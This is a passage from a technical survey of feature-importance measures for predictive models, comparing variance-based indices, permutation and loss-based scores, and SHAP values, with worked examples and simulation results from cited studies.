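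The division makes the score depend on the feature's units, a drawback that Shapley effects avoid. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its score by a million, so ranking the features requires a common scale. Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider a version that estimates what the total index would be if x_i were independent of the other features. This removes the effect of correlation but requires extrapolation again. In one of their simulations, a second feature was almost a function of the first, and the estimate was too low because the fitted model had to predict in regions without data. They recommend the simpler division.

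One can also score the copies together. The first-order index, total index and Shapley effect all extend to groups. In the example with 2x1 + x2, the group of x1 and its copies receives 4 under all three. This works well when the groups are obvious, as with several measures of the same debt, but features with moderate correlations do not fall into clear groups.

### Sharing in proportion

Another response keeps the idea of dividing up the variance but changes the rule. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, start from the problem that an unused feature can receive a share, which the literature calls "Shapley's joke". Their proportional marginal effects favor features that the prediction cannot do without. For two features, the rule divides the variance in proportion to the total indices:

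PME_i = Var(f) · T_i/(T_1 + T_2)

With more features, one can remove them one at a time and assign each the variance lost when it is removed. The Shapley effect gives all removal orders equal weight. Herin and colleagues weight each order by 1 divided by the product of its cumulative losses, so orders that begin with dispensable features count most. Nearly all the weight then goes to orders that remove an unused feature first, when no variance is lost by removing it. They prove that unused features receive zero and all others a positive share, provided that no feature is a function of the others.

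The table compares the four scores for standard normal features.

| Predictor and correlation | Feature | First-order | Total | Shapley | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2, 0.5 | x1 or x2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| x1x2, 0.9 | x1 or x2 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| x1, 0.9 | x1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 | 1 |
| x1, 0.9 | x2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0 |
| x1 + 2x2, −0.75 | x1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
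| x1 + 2x2, −0.75 | x2 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.60 |

The two rules for dividing the variance differ most when correlated features have very different coefficients. Herin and colleagues analyze x1 + βx2 + x3, where x1 is independent of the others and the correlation between x2 and x3 approaches 1. If β is 3, x2 and x3 together account for 16 of the total variance of 17 in the limit. Their Shapley effects approach 8 each, while their proportional effects approach 14.4 and 1.6. The proportional split reflects this predictor's coefficients, 3 and 1. But if x2 and x3 are nearly identical, a model with the coefficients reversed would make almost the same predictions, so the split is little evidence of which feature matters in the world.

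Proportional effects also do not solve the problem of exact copies. If x2 is a copy of x1 and f = x1, removing either feature loses none of the explained variance and removing both loses all of it, so the rule treats the two features the same and gives each half. The share of x2 is zero at every correlation below 1 and jumps to half at 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection therefore still applies to duplicated columns, but not to imperfectly correlated features that the model does not use.

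### Selecting features before dividing the variance

Huang and Joseph address the problem by first removing redundant features. Their method, FIRST, estimates total indices directly from data by comparing the outcomes of cases with similar values of the other features. It adds features one at a time as long as they help, then removes any that are no longer needed. A two-stage version from 2025 computes Shapley effects only for the selected features and sets the rest to zero. Ideally, the unused x2 then gets zero, and only one of several exact copies is kept and receives the full share. The choice of copy is arbitrary, so the result is useful for choosing a small set of features but not for deciding that a particular column is irrelevant.

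Selection does not help with a feature that the model uses only very slightly. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the example x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where x3 has correlation 0.9 with x1. If x3 passes the selection, it receives 20% of the variance under the Shapley rule, but only 0.00005% under the proportional one. Their method, PRIME, therefore selects features first and then computes proportional effects for those that remain. If the true set of necessary features is unique, selecting a few too many does not change the exact shares. Neighboring cases can have different outcomes just because they are some distance apart, so PRIME also replaces the comparison of neighbors with small linear regressions.

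Cho and Joseph tested PRIME on a standard function with five active features,

10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − ½)² + 10x4 + 5x5

plus noise. They added five features that the function ignores, each strongly correlated with one of the active ones. With 100 rows and a correlation of 0.9 (before they rescaled the features), PRIME usually gave all five ignored features zero. The two-stage Shapley method often credited two of them. Average absolute SHAP values from boosted trees gave nonzero importance to all five, but these describe the fitted trees, which may really have used the correlated features.

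The next table shows the average error of the estimated proportional effects over 30 datasets. An error of 0.1 means a method assigned roughly a tenth of the total importance to the wrong features. The earlier estimator compares neighboring cases and uses all ten features.

| Rows of data | PRIME | PRIME without selection | Earlier estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| 200 | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.773 |
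| 500 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Most of the improvement comes from better estimation rather than selection, since PRIME is far more accurate than the earlier estimator even when it keeps all ten features. Selection mainly saves time by reducing the number of subsets, which fell from 1,024 to a median of 32. PRIME was the fastest of the four methods that Cho and Joseph compared. The errors measure how well each method recovers proportional effects, so they are not evidence that proportional effects define importance better than Shapley effects do.

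Much of the difficulty in this experiment comes from having only noisy outcomes. With a trained predictor, an analyst can change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes, which directly identifies the features the model ignores. The analyst must still choose how to divide the variance among correlated features that the model does use.

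## Importance as a loss of accuracy

Variance-based scores do not use the outcome y, so a feature can score high even if it changes the predictions without making them more accurate. Loss-based scores measure how much accuracy the predictions lose when the feature is removed. A trained model needs a value for every feature, however, so the analyst has to choose how to remove one, and loss-based scores differ mainly in this choice.

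### Four ways to take a feature away

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. One shuffles the feature's column across the data, leaves the other columns and the outcomes as they are, and measures how much the loss rises:

PI_i = E[L(y, f(x_i′, x_−i))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Here L is the loss, x_−i stands for the other features, and x_i′ is a value of x_i from a randomly chosen case. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply the idea to any fixed model and call it model reliance. They divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, but most of their results hold for either version. They also replace the single random shuffle with an average over all n(n − 1) ways of combining one row's x_i with another row's outcome and remaining features, so the result doesn't depend on a particular shuffle.

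Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula but draws x_i′ from its distribution given the other features, which avoids unrealistic combinations.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, removes a feature, trains a second model on the remaining features and compares its loss with the original model's. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance. LOCO compares two models produced by the same training procedure, so it does not measure how much either model uses the feature.

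SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They define the value of a set of features S as the reduction in loss from knowing those features:

v(S) = E[L(F_0, y)] − E[L(F_S(x), y)]

The SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley share of this reduction, which is the average improvement from adding that feature when features are added in random order. The definition uses the conditional value function for F_S.

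### How the scores relate to the variance indices

With squared loss, these scores have simple links to the variance indices when f is the conditional mean of y given the features. The conditional mean is the most accurate predictor possible, and its error y − f averages to zero at every combination of feature values.

Write f′ for the prediction after x_i′ has replaced x_i. Since y − f′ = (y − f) + (f − f′),

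PI_i = E[(f − f′)²] + 2E[(y − f)(f − f′)]

The last term is zero because y − f averages to zero for all values of x and x_i′. If x_i′ is drawn from the conditional distribution, half of E[(f − f′)²] equals the total index by Jansen's formula. The total index is the variance that remains once all the other features are known. Conditional permutation importance is therefore twice the total index. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

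The best predictor without x_i is F_−i, the average of f given the other features. If retraining in LOCO finds this predictor, the squared error increases by E[(f − F_−i)²], which is the total index.

Shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error twice as much as retraining without it, because shuffling substitutes a wrong value for the feature, while retraining uses the average prediction given the other features, F_−i. The original prediction and the prediction with the redrawn value each differ from F_−i by a mean square of T_i, the total index. These two differences are independent given the other features, so their mean squares add up to 2T_i.

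For SAGE, the expected squared error of F_S is the noise variance plus Var(f) − Var(F_S). Subtracting this from the error of the constant prediction gives v(S) = Var(F_S). The Shapley effect divides this same quantity among the features, so the two scores are equal.

In the three-feature example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, replacing x1 with a new draw x1′ changes the prediction by (x1 − x1′)(1 + x2 + x2x3). The mean squares of the two factors are 2 and 3, so the permutation importance of x1 is 6. The table assumes that y is f plus independent noise and that all features are standard normal.

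| Predictor | Feature | Marginal permutation | Conditional permutation | LOCO | Conditional SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature example, independent | x1 or x2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 11/6 |
| Three-feature example, independent | x3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4/3 |
| x1x2, correlation 0.5 | x1 or x2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| x1x2, correlation 0.9 | x1 or x2 | 3.62 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.905 |
| x1, correlation 0.9 | x1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
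| x1, correlation 0.9 | x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 |

The last row uses conditional averages, following Covert and colleagues' definition of SAGE. In their experiments, however, they draw the missing features from their marginal distribution, which is much easier. With marginal averages, x1 would get 1 and the unused x2 would get 0. SAGE values from software that uses marginal averages are therefore not Shapley effects when features are dependent, even if the model is perfect.

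*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) explains that the Shapley value under squared loss is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the submodels that contain the feature. LOCO uses only the largest of these. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that averaging over the others takes a great deal of computation and adds little.

### When the model is wrong

No trained model is exactly the conditional mean, so the cross term 2E[(y − f)(f − f′)] is rarely zero. It is negative when the changes x_i makes to the prediction tend to be errors. Suppose y = −x1 but the model predicts x1, where x1 has mean 0 and variance 1. The first term is 2 and the cross term is −4, so the permutation importance is −2. Shuffling x1 halves the loss from 4 to 2, because a random value gives a smaller error on average than the true one. Fisher and colleagues point out that when a model has negative importance for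 a feature, the same class of models usually contains one that is at least as accurate and does not rely on that feature.

A positive score can hide the same problem. For a linear model with independent features, their formula gives a permutation importance of 2βb times the variance of x1, where β is the model's coefficient on x1 and b is the true one. If x1 has variance 1, y = x1 and the model predicts 3x1, the score is 6, three times that of the correct model. But the model's mean squared error is 4, while always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The feature looks essential because permutation replaces x1 with a random value, which the model also multiplies by 3.

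The scores differ even in sign in the earlier case, where the predictor is x1 + x2 + x1x2, the outcome is y = x2, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Feature | Total index | Shapley effect | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| x2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Permutation importance gives x1 a score of zero because shuffling replaces one source of noise with another equally bad one. SAGE gives it a negative score because averaging x1 out removes the noise. The SAGE values add up to −1 because the model does worse overall than always predicting the mean.

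Two accurate models can give the same feature very different scores. Suppose x1 and x2 each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and y = x1. The model f = x2 then has a mean squared error of only 0.02, but the permutation importance of x1 is 0 in this model and 2 in the model f = x1. Fisher and colleagues compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all the models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they looked at models that predict its scores well, and found that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not its dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

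### Shuffling correlated features

Marginal shuffling extrapolates when features are dependent, as partial dependence does. On the four rows used earlier, (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 1), x1x2 equals 2, so it agrees with a model that always returns 2. If y is also 2 in every row, both models have zero error on these rows. Combining each x1 with the x2 of the other three rows gives 12 new points, where the mean squared error of x1x2 is 164/12, or about 13.7. The permutation importance of x1 is therefore about 13.7 for x1x2 and 0 for the constant model.

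For a model that equals the conditional mean, marginal permutation importance has three parts:

PI_i = T_i + E[Var(f′ | x_−i)] + E[(F_−i − G_−i)²]

G_−i is the average of f over the whole population's values of x_i, with the other features fixed. The second part is the variance of f over those values, and the third is the squared gap between the conditional and marginal averages. For x1x2 with correlation 0.5, the parts are 0.75, 1 and 0.75, which add up to 2.5. As the correlation rises, the squared gap grows faster than the total index falls, so the score can rise even when the model is correct everywhere.

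In practice, the model is also unlikely to be correct at the new points. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, later revised with Zhou, tested this with a known function:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10

plus a little noise. Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x1 and x2, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions to samples of 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance.

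With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the right order. At a correlation of 0.9, linear regression still did, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, even though all five have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The distortion therefore occurs when features are correlated and the model is flexible, which is a very common combination. Larger samples removed it when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

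A smaller experiment shows where the errors come from. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. In the region containing the data, the forest learned that only x1 matters. But in the regions without data, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree returned an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. Shuffling x2 moves cases into these regions and changes their predictions, so x2 appears important. Neural networks' predictions there instead varied greatly from one training run to the next, which also raises the score.

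Hooker and Mentch used real data on hourly bicycle rentals to compare a random forest's usual permutation scores with scores obtained by shuffling a feature and then training a new forest. Temperature ranked high on the usual scores but low on the scores from retraining. They warn that someone selecting features by the usual scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly harming later analysis.

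### Restricting the shuffle

Borgonovo and colleagues try to keep shuffled rows within the data. They use ranks to transform each feature to a normal distribution, then predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features. They shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original units. A person's new income, for example, would be plausible for someone with the same age and debts. If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, the new rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones. Another of their methods generates the new values with knockoffs, which are artificial features designed to have the same dependence as the originals.

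They repeated the ten-feature experiment, taking twice the total index as the correct score. For x1, this score is 0.167 when the features are independent and falls to about 0.03 at a correlation of 0.9. That is lower than the score of x7, even though x7 has half the coefficient. Both restricted methods came close to the correct scores for linear models and neural networks, but their results varied more for random forests. The test favored these methods because the data came from a Gaussian copula.

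With unrestricted shuffling, the linear models and networks scored x1 about the same as under independence, and the forests scored it higher. Borgonovo and colleagues count all of these scores as wrong, but 0.167 is the correct marginal permutation importance for a linear function at any correlation. It measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the input x1, while 0.03 measures how much it depends on information available only from x1. The forests' scores are too high by either standard.

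Results were more extreme on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. A linear regression with pairwise interactions explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. The share of land zoned for large lots ranked first, with an unrestricted score of about 220. House values have a variance of 84, and realistic shuffling can raise an accurate model's squared error by at most about twice that. The score fell to 0.72 with shuffled prediction errors, and property tax and access to highways became the most important features. With knockoffs, the score was still 54. Both methods should give the same answer if their shared assumption holds, so the 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption fails here or that at least one of the estimates is poor.

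The random forest was much less affected on these data, even though forests did worst in the simulation. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict absurd house prices as a linear model with interactions can. It can still divide importance wrongly between correlated features.

### Retraining without retraining

LOCO never evaluates a model outside the data, but it requires training a new model for every feature. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, dropping a feature and retraining ranked the features the same way as conditional permutation, apart from sampling error. Both methods gave x1 and x2 lower scores as the correlation between them rose.

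Random forest packages call their permutation score the mean decrease in accuracy, or MDA, but compute it in different ways. In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) prove that these versions approach different quantities as the sample grows, so two packages can disagree however much data they have. Their replacement, the Sobol-MDA, keeps the trees but ignores every split on the feature being scored. A case that reaches such a split follows both branches, and the prediction comes from the training rows that match it on the remaining splits. Without retraining the forest, this consistently estimates how much accuracy it would lose if it were retrained without the feature. In their experiments, the Sobol-MDA selected features better than its competitors.

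### Splitting a score into its sources

A LOCO score of zero may belong to a useless feature or to a valuable one with a close substitute. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate these cases with a method called DIP. They start from the best approximation of f by a sum g_i(x_i) + g_−i(x_−i), where g_−i may contain any interactions among the other features. The remainder h is the interaction between x_i and the rest. The LOCO score is then

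LOCO_i = Var(E[f | x_i]) + Var(h) − Dep_i

The first term is what the feature explains alone, and the second is what only its interactions can explain. The last term is the effect of dependence:

Dep_i = Var(E[g_i | x_−i]) + Var(E[g_−i | x_i]) + 2Cov(g_i, g_−i)

The two variances measure how well each side can predict the other's contribution.

For x1x2 with correlation 0.5, the numbers all come from the earlier hierarchically orthogonal components. The feature x1 alone explains a variance of 0.5, and the interaction has variance 0.45. Each main effect is 0.4(x² − 1), and the part of it that the other feature predicts has variance 0.02. Twice the covariance of the main effects is 0.16, so the dependence term is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.20. The score is 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.75, as in the table. At a correlation of 0.577, the first-order and total indices are equal because interaction adds 1/3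 and dependence removes 1/3, which the two indices alone would not show.

Dependence can also raise a score. König and colleagues imagine an exam in which homework adds four points and a review session adds two. Half of the students do their homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter in total do both or neither. Attendance alone explains none of the variance in points, because students who attend have usually skipped their homework and the two effects cancel. Once homework is known, attendance explains a variance of 0.75, which is its LOCO score. All of that score comes from dependence, although the effects on points are additive.

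They applied the method to 6,496 wines with quality ratings. Residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores because of its relation with density. Sugar makes wine denser, and the two have opposite effects on the rating, so neither is very useful for predicting the rating unless the other is known. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its score was near zero because volatile acidity provided most of the same information. In California housing data, longitude and latitude scored highest, mainly because of interactions.

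The method needs only three additional model fits for each feature: one with the feature alone, one with all the others, and one for the sum. König and colleagues fit these models to the outcome because they want to learn about the world, but someone studying a particular trained model can fit them to its predictions instead. The interaction term combines a feature's interactions with all the others, so finding which of them matter requires repeating the analysis for pairs.

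### SAGE in practice

To estimate SAGE values, Covert and colleagues draw a random case and a random feature order, reveal the features one at a time, and record how much the loss falls at each step. Over many draws, the average fall for each feature approaches its SAGE value. On a bank marketing dataset with 16 features, they used 512 background rows to average out the missing features, so each draw took about 8,000 predictions.

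One experiment tested whether the scores reflect predictive power by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of features and correlating each model's performance with the total importance of its features.

| Method | Bank marketing | Bicycle demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
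| Retraining without one feature | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

Retraining without one feature failed on the digits because no single pixel matters when its neighbors remain. SAGE did much better, but hardly better than permutation importance, which takes far less computation. SAGE had a clearer advantage for models trained on only the highest-ranked pixels.

SAGE is not a general method for choosing features, despite good results of this kind. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley conditions do not lead to a suitable subset. A feature can have a high share because it improves predictions when added to many small subsets, even if it adds nothing to the features already chosen.

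The scores also need error bars. Covert and colleagues provide intervals, but these measure only how far the random sampling used to estimate the scores has converged, not how much the scores could change with a different dataset. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals that account for the data. The method fits a copula on part of the data and uses it to average out missing features for the remaining rows. It then treats the feature's contributions across rows as a sample and computes the standard error of their mean.

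The square of a noisy difference is too large on average. If F_S is an average of 20 random draws, its squared difference from f is too high by a twentieth of the variance of those draws. Gnasso splits the draws into halves, computes the difference from f with each half, and multiplies the two differences. The errors of the halves are independent and average to zero, so the product does not have this bias.

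In a simulation with five features and 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions, which is consistent with 95% coverage. The features were independent and the predictor was linear, which is the easiest case for a method meant for dependent features. If the copula has the wrong form, the interval centers on the wrong value, and Gnasso bounds this error.

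Gnasso calls the score loss-based, but its loss compares F_S with the full prediction f instead of the outcome y. Covert and colleagues note that SAGE with f in place of y gives exactly the Shapley effect. The intervals therefore describe a feature's share of the variance of the predictions. They can show that a feature carries information about the predictions, but not that it makes them more accurate.

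### What the outcome adds

A score that uses y can reveal features that have stopped working. Covert and colleagues corrupted the test data for a model that predicted responses to bank marketing, for example by adding one to every month. Accuracy fell, and so did the SAGE value of the month, which pointed to the source of the fault. A variance-based score may not change after such an error, since the model's predictions may vary as much with the wrong month as they did with the right one.

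Loss-based scores also apply to classification. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and the classifier is the best possible, v(S) is the mutual information between the class and the features in S. This measures how much those features reduce uncertainty about the class.

Variance-based scores have the advantage of not requiring outcomes. A bank may wait years to learn which new borrowers default, but it can compute total indices for this month's applicants today. Variance-based scores are also better at showing whether a model uses a feature. Suppose that y = x1 and the model predicts x1 + 0.5x2, with independent features of variance 1. On new data, x2 has a permutation importance of 0 and a SAGE value of −0.25, but its total index is 0.25. If x2 were an applicant's gender, an auditor who relied on permutation importance would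 miss that it changes every applicant's prediction.

However, a variance-based score does not show whether the model itself is poor. Some researchers run the same study with many combinations of analytical choices, train a model to predict the result from the choices, and use the model's importance scores to find the choices that matter. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) found that such models often fit poorly, so their scores can misrepresent the study. When researchers have run every combination, they don't need a model, because they can compute the variance indices directly from the results.

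## SHAP values and their averages

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time, such as the risk estimate for a single loan applicant. Each feature's value is its share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Many analysts average the absolute values over the data to rank the features of the whole model, but this ranking can differ from rankings based on variance or accuracy.

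### A SHAP value as a sum of components

In game theory, a game assigns a value v(S) to every set S of players. The Shapley value of player i in a game with d players is

φ_i = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that lack i

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order, so φ_i is the average amount that i adds when it joins. For SHAP values, the players are the features and v(S) is F_S(x), the value function at the case x. For Shapley effects, v(S) is the variance of F_S.

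F_S(x) is the sum of the components of all subsets of S. The Shapley rule therefore divides each component equally among its features, just as it divides an interaction's variance in the Shapley effect:

φ_i(x) = Σ f_T(x_T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

In the three-feature example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with independent standard normal features, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1x2/2 + x1x2x3/3. For the case (1, −1, 2), the five components are 1, −1, 2, −1 and −2. The SHAP values of x1, x2 and x3 are −1/6, −13/6 and 4/3, which add up to the prediction, −1, since the average prediction is 0. The SHAP value of x1 is slightly negative even though its main effect is 1.

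This formula does not require independent features. Marginal components give interventional SHAP values, and conditional components give observational ones. Hiabu and colleagues proved the marginal case. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, derived the same formula for conditional expectations. They later clarified that the formula always holds, but its terms are functional ANOVA components in the classical sense only if the features are independent.

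Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved more generally that decompositions of f correspond one-to-one with value functions that depend only on the features in S and equal f when S contains all the features. The value function for a given decomposition is the sum of the components of all subsets of S. They trace the formula for φ_i to Grabisch's 1997 work and list several later rediscoveries.

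Every way of splitting f therefore has its own SHAP values. For example, Ferrere and colleagues compute them from hierarchically orthogonal components. The table shows the three versions for f = x1x2 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, with standard normal features whose correlation is 0.5. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 1.5 to divide between the two features.

| Decomposition | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
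|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 1.50 | 0 |
| Hierarchically orthogonal | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The conditional version gives x2 a value of zero because the expected prediction given x2 = 1 is 0.5, the same as the average, and the expected prediction given x1 = 2 is already 2, the model's prediction at this point. In the simulation described earlier, TreeSHAP's output was usually closest to the third version.

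The formula also explains why software can often estimate SHAP values from few sets of features. If f has no interactions of three or more features, φ_i is the average of what x_i adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. Herren and colleagues show for six features that, without such interactions, the 12 sets the shap library evaluates first (those with one feature or all but one) are enough. With 20 features, 40 such sets would be enough instead of about a million. A three-way interaction would make this shortcut inexact, because each of the three features would receive half of the interaction instead of a third.

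### Contributions that cancel

If the predictor is additive, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is its main effect, even when the features are dependent. A plot of the values against the feature then shows the main effect's curve. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on an additive model of real data with KernelSHAP, a common program that estimates SHAP values by weighted regression, and the values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. With interactions, cases with the same x_i can have different SHAP values, so the points scatter.

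This mixing explains the earlier example by Hiabu and colleagues, in which x1 has a SHAP value of zero at x1 = 1, x2 = −0.7. For their predictor, x1 + x2 + 2x1x2 with correlation 0.3, the marginal components are

f_0 = 0.6, f_1 = x1 − 0.6, f_2 = x2 − 0.6, f_12 = 2x1x2 + 0.6

Half of the interaction is −0.4 at this point, so x1 has a SHAP value of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and x2 has a SHAP value of −1.3 − 0.4 = −1.7. SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference from the average prediction to x2, even though changing x1 from 1 to 0 would raise the prediction from −1.1 to −0.7.

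A feature can also have a nonzero SHAP value when changing it would not change the prediction. When x2 = −0.5, the prediction is −0.5 whatever the value of x1, but the SHAP value of x1 is 0.5x1 − 0.3, which is 0.7 at x1 = 2. A SHAP value compares a case with the population and, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out, does not describe how the predictor behaves near that case.

Hiabu and colleagues conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation cannot be meaningful unless it lists all the interactions. The problem also arises when features are independent. The SHAP value of x1 is then x1(1 + x2), which is zero whenever x2 = −1, even though raising x1 by 1 then lowers the prediction by 1. SHAP values also depend on the value function. If the features are normal with correlation 0.3, the observational SHAP value of x1 in the original case is about 0.41.

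### The mean absolute SHAP value

To rank features globally, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over the data:

importance of x_i = E|φ_i(x)|

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, support the mean absolute SHAP value with two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough now matters more than fever. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the mean absolute SHAP values in the second tree are 25 for cough and 20 for fever. Gain, a standard score that adds up the reduction in error at each feature's splits, ranks fever first because the second tree splits on cough before fever.

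The mean absolute SHAP value is better than gain here, but it is still subject to the cancellation. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. For the predictor x1 + x2, the SHAP value of x1 is x1, and its mean absolute value is 1. Adding 2x1x2 to the predictor triples its variance, from 2 to 6. The SHAP value of x1 becomes x1 + x1x2, which is 2 or −2 when x2 = 1 and 0 when x2 = −1. Its mean absolute value is still 1 despite the added interaction, whereas the Shapley effect of x1 rises from 1 to 3.

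Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking absolute values before adding up the components:

E[Σ |f_S(x_S)|/|S|], summed over all sets S that contain i

This score gives x1 a value of 1 before the interaction is added and 2 afterwards. The paper also suggests reporting E|f_S| separately for every component, which here gives 1 for each main effect and 2 for the interaction.

Marginal components complicate both alternatives when features are dependent. For the function x1x2, where the features have means of 0 and correlation r, each main effect is the constant −r. Its mean absolute value is therefore |r|, even though the partial dependence curve is flat. Subtracting each component's mean first gives a score of 0. Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not yet have the kind of theoretical justification that other importance scores have.

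### Not a share of the variance

Someone might expect the variance of a feature's SHAP values to equal its Shapley effect, since both come from the same rule. In the three-feature example, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1x2/2 + x1x2x3/3. Its terms are uncorrelated, so its variance is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 49/36

The Shapley effect of x1 is 11/6, or 66/36. The difference arises because the Shapley effect takes the variance of each interaction and then divides it by the number of features involved. A SHAP value divides the interaction itself by that number, which divides its variance by the number squared. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, for independent features, the Shapley rule divides component values in the game for SHAP values and component variances in the game for Shapley effects.

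The variances of the SHAP values are 49/36, 49/36 and 40/36, which add up to about 3.83, while f has variance 5. The rest comes from covariances, because features that share an interaction have correlated SHAP values. With independent features, the covariance of φ_i with the prediction equals the Shapley effect, which is 11/6 for x1. An analyst who already has SHAP values can therefore estimate Shapley effects with almost no extra computation.

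Because SHAP-based scores reduce interactions more strongly, they favor features with large main effects. Hiabu and colleagues illustrate this with boosted trees fitted to the function

x1 + x3 + x2x3 − 2x2x3x4

x1 and x3 were about equally important by mean absolute SHAP value, and x2 and x4 were less important. The table gives exact scores for the function itself when the features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1.

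| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Absolute values by component | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x2 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| x3 | 1.08 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| x4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

All three scores rank x3 first. The feature x1, which has no interactions, comes second by mean absolute SHAP value, third by component and last by Shapley effect.

Hiabu and colleagues made the same comparison for boosted trees that predict bicycle rentals. The SHAP-based score gives one number each to the hour, the temperature and whether it is a working day. The component-based scores show that hour and temperature have both main effects and interactions, while working day has almost no main effect and matters through its interactions. The component plots show that working days bring more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon, so the effects largely cancel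 on average. The SHAP-based scores alone do not show that working day changes the timing of demand more than its level.

### A score of zero for a feature in use

Cancellation can hide a feature completely. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that scientists in many fields drop features with small mean absolute SHAP values. On ring-shaped data, they construct a predictor that clearly depends on x1, even though the interventional SHAP value of x1 is zero in every real case.

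A smaller example works in the same way. Let the five cases (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally likely, and let

f = x1 − 5x1x2²

At least one feature is 0 in every row, so the second term vanishes and the prediction always equals x1. With x1 set to 1 in all five rows, the predictions are 1 three times and −4 twice, with an average of −1. The overall mean is 0, so the main effect of x1 at 1 is −1. For the row (1, 0), the interaction is 2, and the SHAP value of x1 is the main effect plus half the interaction, −1 + 1 = 0. It is also 0 in the other four rows. The SHAP value of x2 is therefore the whole prediction, although x2 contributes nothing to the prediction in any of the five rows.

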